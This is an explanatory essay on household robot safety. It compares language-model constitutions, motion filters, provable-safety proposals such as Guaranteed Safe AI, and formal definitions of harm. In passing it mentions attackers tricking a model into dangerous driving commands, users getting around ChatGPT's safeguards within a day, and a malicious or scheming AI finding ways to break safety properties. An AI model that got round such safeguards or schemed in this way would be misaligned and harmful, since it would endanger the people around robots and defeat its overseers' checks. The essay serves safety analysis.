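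Jindal and colleagues hope that better models will eventually meet functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508. SIL 2, one of that standard's safety levels, allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. If the robot runs all day, encounters about two dangerous actions a day, and every missed danger counts as a failure, the model can miss only one dangerous action in about 83,000. Its current accuracy is 97.9 percent, which means it misses about one in 48.

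A formula has errors too, but they are easier to find and fix. If its *adult_in_kitchen* detector mistakes a tall child for an adult, it will do so every time until someone notices and corrects the detector for every robot. A model's mistakes may also recur across a fleet, since all the robots use the same model. To correct them, the engineer can add a sentence to the constitution, but has to rerun the tests to find out whether the change worked and whether it affected any other verdicts.

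### A model for meaning and a filter for motion

Since the model is better at interpreting meaning and the formula is faster, most designs use both. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about safety before acting and sits above low-level systems that handle tasks such as collision avoidance. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. Sermanet and colleagues propose a "safety brain", a separate, protected model that checks each command before it reaches the robot's body.

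They built only the checking step and tested it on seven driving commands from an earlier study in which attackers had tricked a model into dangerous behaviour. With some constitutions, the second model caught all seven. It also caught all seven without a constitution when it was prompted to reason step by step and reminded that the scene was real. With only seven commands tested, the true miss rate could still be as high as 35 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

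Below the model, a safety filter can enforce limits on distance, speed and force like those in ISO 10218. The two layers would deal with four household dangers as follows:

| Danger | Model that judges actions | Filter that limits motion |
|---|---|---|
| Serving peanuts to a guest with an allergy | can refuse, if it knows about the allergy | no effect |
| A child runs towards the moving arm | probably too slow | stops the arm, if a sensor detects the child |
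| The gripper crushes a box of eggs | approves the plan | no effect, if the force is harmless to people |
| The shared camera misses a child on the floor | no effect | no effect |

The comparison with cheese is misleading when only one layer can detect a danger. If the model misses 2 percent of dangerous actions and the filter misses 1 percent, only 0.02 percent get past both, provided that both can detect the danger and their errors are independent. Only the model can detect the danger from the peanuts, so the miss rate there remains 2 percent. If both layers use a camera that overlooks a child once in 200 times, the rate at which both miss the child can't fall below 0.5 percent.

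The layers can also interfere with each other. Suppose the model approves carrying a pan of hot oil to the sink, and the filter then steers the arm around a person and over a baby's cot, a detour the model never checked. A semantic filter, like the one that kept the cup of water away from the laptop, can prevent this if the model identified the cot beforehand as something to keep the oil away from. Otherwise the robot would have to stop and hold the oil while the filter queried the model again.

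Google DeepMind does not offer its models as the protective layer. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the new model can bring a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close, and calls this a key requirement of collaborative safety standards. But the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), prohibits safety-critical uses, including any in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. A manufacturer can instead buy a safety-rated scanner to detect the child running towards the arm. No rated device recognises that a guest is allergic to peanuts, so the household would depend for that on a model whose maker prohibits the use.

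## Proposals to prove that robots will not cause harm

A manufacturer that lets a language model judge a household robot's actions can report how often the model was right in tests, but it can't rule out that the robot will injure someone. Some researchers want developers to supply a mathematical proof of safety, or at least a calculated upper limit on the risk, before they release powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general design for AI systems with such guarantees and uses a household robot as one example. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple then worked, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop the approach.

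### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The design adds three components to the AI: a world model that predicts what may happen after each action, a specification that states which results are acceptable, and a verifier that calculates how well the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The set needs only one distribution if engineers know the odds. If they know only a range, the set contains every distribution in that range, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. The specification assigns each combination of control program and world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates that value or a limit on it.

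Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 7. Most robot rules in use or under test today fall between Levels 2 and 4:

| Level | Kind of specification | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | plain language that a black-box AI interprets | a robot constitution |
| 3 | handwritten formula for a limited property | the separation distance in ISO 10218 |
| 4 | logic whose terms depend on neural networks | a fall rule with a learned detector for distress |
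| 6 | handwritten formula for a comprehensive property | a general ban on harm |
| 7 | everything people might want, in every context | none |

Verifiers have a separate scale, from 0 to 10. Strong guarantees start at Level 8, where the verifier can report after a limited time how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. Even thorough ordinary testing ranks below Level 8.

The household robot in the paper has to clean, fetch things and move around people, "ensuring no harm comes to humans". The example doesn't define harm. The robot's world model covers the layouts of homes, the tasks and the robot's own limits, but the description doesn't mention a model of the people. Without one, a verifier could not check whether anyone gets hurt.

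### Why some researchers accept nothing less than proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In their scheme, an AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification. Secure hardware in a robot, drone or laboratory machine checks the proof and does not operate without a valid one. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard. The checker for Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of code. People would therefore need to understand only the specification and the checker, and would not have to trust the AI that wrote the program and proof.

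They base their argument that no other path exists on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable malicious AI may well find it.

This is a good argument about a computer program whose every state the axioms describe, but it is much weaker for a robot in a room. If the axioms don't describe a cart's brakes, nobody can prove that the cart will stop before a painted line, even if it has good brakes and will stop every time. The theorem guarantees only that some imaginable cart fits the axioms and crosses the line. So a proof may be missing only because the description is incomplete, even though the machine is safe.

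Tegmark and Omohundro also consider whether it is too early to work on proofs when nobody can yet specify "Don't harm humans". They answer that meeting easier specifications would already bring large gains, and give the example of a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials. That is a fair reason to start, but household robots would still lack a specification.

### Comparing harm with what would have happened

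Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparison. An action harms someone to the extent that they would have been better off if the agent had taken some default action instead. For a person who cares only about the outcome, the harm of an action with outcome y is

h = Σ P(y\*) · max(0, U(y\*) − U(y)),

where y\* is an outcome that the default action might have had, P(y\*) is its probability given everything that did happen, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The "max" keeps cases where the person would have been worse off from cancelling out the harm. Those cases count separately, as benefit.

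Calculating harm requires a causal model because outcome statistics alone don't determine it. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80 percent and kills the rest. Both leave 80 percent of patients alive. The first never kills anyone who would have lived without it, but the second does in 10 percent of cases. If a hospital knew only the survival rates, 50 percent untreated and 80 percent with the second treatment, it could conclude only that such deaths occur in somewhere between 0 and 20 percent of cases. A robot's log has the same limitation because it records what happened to a person, not what would have happened otherwise.

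Suppose a care robot sees someone stumble at the top of a step. If it stands by, the person breaks a hip with probability 0.8 and recovers their balance with probability 0.2. If it pushes them back from the step, they don't fall but always get a bruise. Let U be 1 for an unhurt person, 0.9 for a bruise and 0.3 for a broken hip, and let standing by be the default.

In the 20 percent of cases where the person would have recovered anyway, the push lowers their utility by 0.1, so its expected harm is 0.02. In the other 80 percent, it raises their utility by 0.6, so its expected benefit is 0.48. The difference, 0.46, equals the gain in average utility from 0.44 to 0.9, as a theorem in the paper requires.

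Richens and colleagues then let a designer penalise harm more heavily than a simple average would. The robot maximises U − λh, where λ is its "harm aversion". In this example, it pushes if λ is below 23 and lets the person fall if λ is higher. If the chance of a fall were only 0.2, the robot would stand by once λ exceeded 0.5. The formula doesn't determine how averse to harm a robot should be.

It also needs a utility for every injury. With a fall probability of 0.2 and λ at zero, pushing scores 0.04 higher than standing by. If someone rates a bruise at 0.85 instead of 0.9, standing by scores 0.01 higher. A frail person who takes blood thinners might reasonably rate a bruise even lower.

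### Harm as the cause of a worse outcome

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm using a default level of utility instead of a default action. In Dalrymple and colleagues' summary, an event causes harm if the outcome is worse than the default utility and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

If the robot can only push or stand by, and the person would otherwise have fallen, then whatever the default, the push causes no harm because standing by would have been worse. This matches most people's judgement. Suppose the robot could also have taken the person's arm, which would have left them unhurt. The table gives the verdicts when the person would otherwise have fallen.

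| | Counterfactual, default "stand by" | Counterfactual, default "take the arm" | Causal, default utility 0.3 | Causal, default utility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0 | 0.1 | no harm | harm |
| Stand by | 0 | 0.7 | no harm | harm |

Under both definitions, whether a robot that watches someone fall has caused harm depends on the default. If the designer takes standing by as the baseline, failing to help never counts as harm, because an action can't be worse than itself. The robot also causes no harm in this case if the default utility is set to 0.3, on the grounds that a person who is already falling can expect no better than a broken hip.

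Beckers and colleagues see an advantage in letting people disagree about the default, because it makes clear what their dispute is about. They imagine a patient who dies after an automated system overlooks an operable tumour. The family compares the death with what a human doctor would have achieved, while the hospital compares it only with outcomes possible under its policy of using the system, which is more accurate than doctors overall. Each side has a consistent answer to whether the hospital harmed the patient. But a robot's controller has to use one default, so someone must settle the dispute before the robot starts work.

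The causal definition handles another kind of case better than the simple formula. Suppose a robot knocks someone over a second before a runaway trolley would have. If the default is standing by, the simple formula gives zero harm, because the person would have fallen either way. Under the causal definition, the analyst can hold fixed the fact that the trolley never hit the person. Without the robot, the person would then have stayed upright, so the robot caused the fall. Richens and colleagues supply a more complicated version of the formula for such cases.

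This method also counts many omissions as causes. If the model includes a loose rug that the robot could have straightened an hour earlier, leaving it alone may count as causing the fall, but the robot is blameless if the rug isn't in the model. Whoever chooses the variables and alternative actions therefore decides how much care the robot owes people. The definition also determines only whether harm occurred, so the last column of the table treats a bruise and a broken hip alike. Beckers and colleagues provide a measure of how much harm occurred in a separate paper.

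Dalrymple and colleagues, including Halpern, call the definition an appealing starting point but say that implementing it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### Errors in the world model

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone can prove a real AI system safe and says that a proof may become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". The worry about physics is slight for a kitchen robot. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics is accurate under the conditions in which AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions.

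More seriously, they concede that perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physical laws. Similarly, whether a push leaves a bruise or cracks a rib depends on the person's bones, which the robot cannot measure.

Small errors in the robot's measurements also grow quickly. If the stumbling person is modelled as a weight balanced one metre above the feet and doesn't react, an error of 1 centimetre in the weight's estimated position becomes 11 centimetres after one second, which is easily enough to decide whether they fall. People do react, and the robot can't predict exactly how.

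Engineers can allow for a faulty model by putting its error rate into the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a robot that works eight hours a day and takes one step a second, an ε of one in a million gives these results:

| Period | Steps | Guaranteed probability that the proof holds |
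|---|---|---|
| One day | 28,800 | 97% |
| One month (30 days) | 864,000 | 42% |
| One year | 10.5 million | 0.003% |

The bound is pessimistic because most model errors hurt nobody. But to guarantee a 99 percent probability of no harm over a year, ε would have to be about one in a billion. Demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence would take roughly 870,000 hours of operation without a model error. The proof would therefore replace tests of the robot with equally demanding tests of the world model.

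Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to doubts about world models. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that a regulator can challenge them. This is true and useful, although an explicit assumption can still be wrong. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This may apply to a scheming superintelligence, but a robot can knock an old man down the stairs without an accurate model of the world, so the danger it poses does not show that such models are possible.

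As a practical measure, they propose monitoring the assumptions while the system runs and handing over to a trustworthy backup when an assumption fails. For instance, a robot that detects a slippery floor could slow down. They also suggest verifying behaviour for a limited period and renewing permission to operate only after another check, much as SARA shield approves one short movement of a robot arm at a time. Monitoring works if it detects the error before the injury, but if a person has brittle bones, the first sign that the model was wrong may be a fracture.

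### People who might do anything

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an accurate model of human behaviour would amount to a human-level AI, which people could hardly inspect. They suggest describing a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Robot engineers already do this when they assume that a worker may move in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second.

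This caution slows the robot when applied to separation distances, but when applied to harm it can lead to a worse decision. In the example of the person at the step, suppose the engineers know only that the chance of a fall is between 0.2 and 0.8. The expected harm of the push, compared with standing by, is then between 0.02 and 0.08. If the specification limits expected harm to 0.05, the verifier must reject the push because it can't exclude 0.08. It would accept standing by, which counts as zero harm, even though the push gives the person a better average outcome at every probability in the range.

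Counting omissions as harm causes the opposite problem. If people may do anything, somebody may climb onto a balcony rail while the robot is washing up, when it could have stayed beside them and caught them. Under a high default utility, washing up counts as causing harm, and almost any other useful behaviour would fail for a similar reason. The wording in the household example, which allows no harm to humans at all, is stricter still, because people also get hurt in ways that no robot could prevent.

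A designer can avoid both problems by replacing the general ban on harm with something narrower to prove, such as a limit on the force with which the robot touches anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such "conservative" specifications where they are sufficient for safety, and they warn about simple substitutes for harm. A measure that tracks harm in normal use may stop doing so once a capable AI optimises against it. For example, a robot that has to minimise contact force would never catch someone who is falling.

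### A proof about a screw

Narrow proofs are most convincing where engineers control nearly everything. In *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026) combine neural networks for perception with explicit rules and a planner whose output a program can check. All three work at Bosch's AI research centre, and their main example is a robot that drives screws.

The robot's cameras identify a screw, a threaded hole and a screwdriver. The planner then queries a database of parts and rules, which returns that the screw fits the hole, that it needs a Phillips driver, and that the torque must not exceed 0.6 newton metres for an M3 thread in that aluminium alloy. The planner produces five actions (pick, align, insert, tighten and verify) and checks them against these constraints before the robot moves. If the torque rises too steeply during tightening, which suggests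 that the screw has gone in crooked, the robot stops, reverses and tries again.

An inspector could read the torque limit, trace it to the table it came from and compare it with the robot's records. A model that turns images directly into movements gives the inspector nothing comparable to check. Wickramarachchi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only relative to the abstract model and its stated assumptions. They present the example as an illustration and report no experiments.

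Even here, some of the facts are uncertain. The hole's thread size comes from the design files, with a confidence of 1.00, but the screw's comes from a vision-language model, with a confidence of 0.70. When the planner checks whether the two fit, it receives "true" with no confidence value. If 0.70 is an accurate probability, three in ten such proofs start from a false premise. The paper says that a planner can screen out doubtful facts, but doesn't set a threshold.

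The limit can also change. In the example, the robot repeatedly jams screws, although every plan that led to a jam had passed its check against the limit of 0.60 newton metres. The system then proposes lowering the limit to 0.55 newton metres, subject to an expert's approval.

### Whether anyone can write down the dangers

The Bosch paper lists elderly care as an application but gives no rules for it. Sinha and colleagues explain why homes are harder than factories. They credit the concise mathematics of safe sets with decades of progress on physical safety, but see nothing comparable for semantic dangers, such as mixing bleach with ammonia to clean a kitchen or giving a one-year-old an uncut blueberry. They consider it infeasible to list all these dangers, so they argue that the case for a robot's safety "must rely heavily on evaluation".

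These positions overlap more than the papers' titles suggest. Sinha and colleagues accept proofs about collisions and would like hardware that detects tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues want tests as part of a portfolio of methods. The Bosch design uses neural networks for vision. The disagreement is about dangers that nobody has listed.

Wickramarachchi and colleagues would keep extending the list with new facts and rules from experts and from the robot's failures. This suits a factory, where a failure usually wastes a screw, but a robot in a home could learn about blueberries from a failure that kills a child.

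A general definition of harm could replace a long list of rules about specific things such as bleach and blueberries. It works only if the robot's world model contains the relevant facts, for instance that bleach reacts with some other cleaning agents to produce a poisonous gas. The list of facts needed would also be long. It may be easier to compile than the rules, since chemists have already documented much about bleach, but nobody can show that it is complete.

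Dalrymple and colleagues object to relying on tests because testers miss things. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Sinha and colleagues want to do much of the evaluation in simulation, backed by a limited number of real trials, because testing dangerous situations with real robots is dangerous, slow and expensive. But a simulator is also a world model, and they note that learned world models predict poorly in situations missing from their training data. If neither the simulator nor the verifier's model includes the reaction between bleach and ammonia, a robot that mixes them could pass both the test and the proof.

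Researchers could measure how serious this gap is using the hospital reports of real injuries that the ASIMOV benchmark already draws on. For a few thousand of those reports, they could give a knowledge base or a world model the situation just before the accident and count how often it predicts the injury. None of these papers reports such a count, and without one it is hard to say how much of the harm in an ordinary home a proof would cover.
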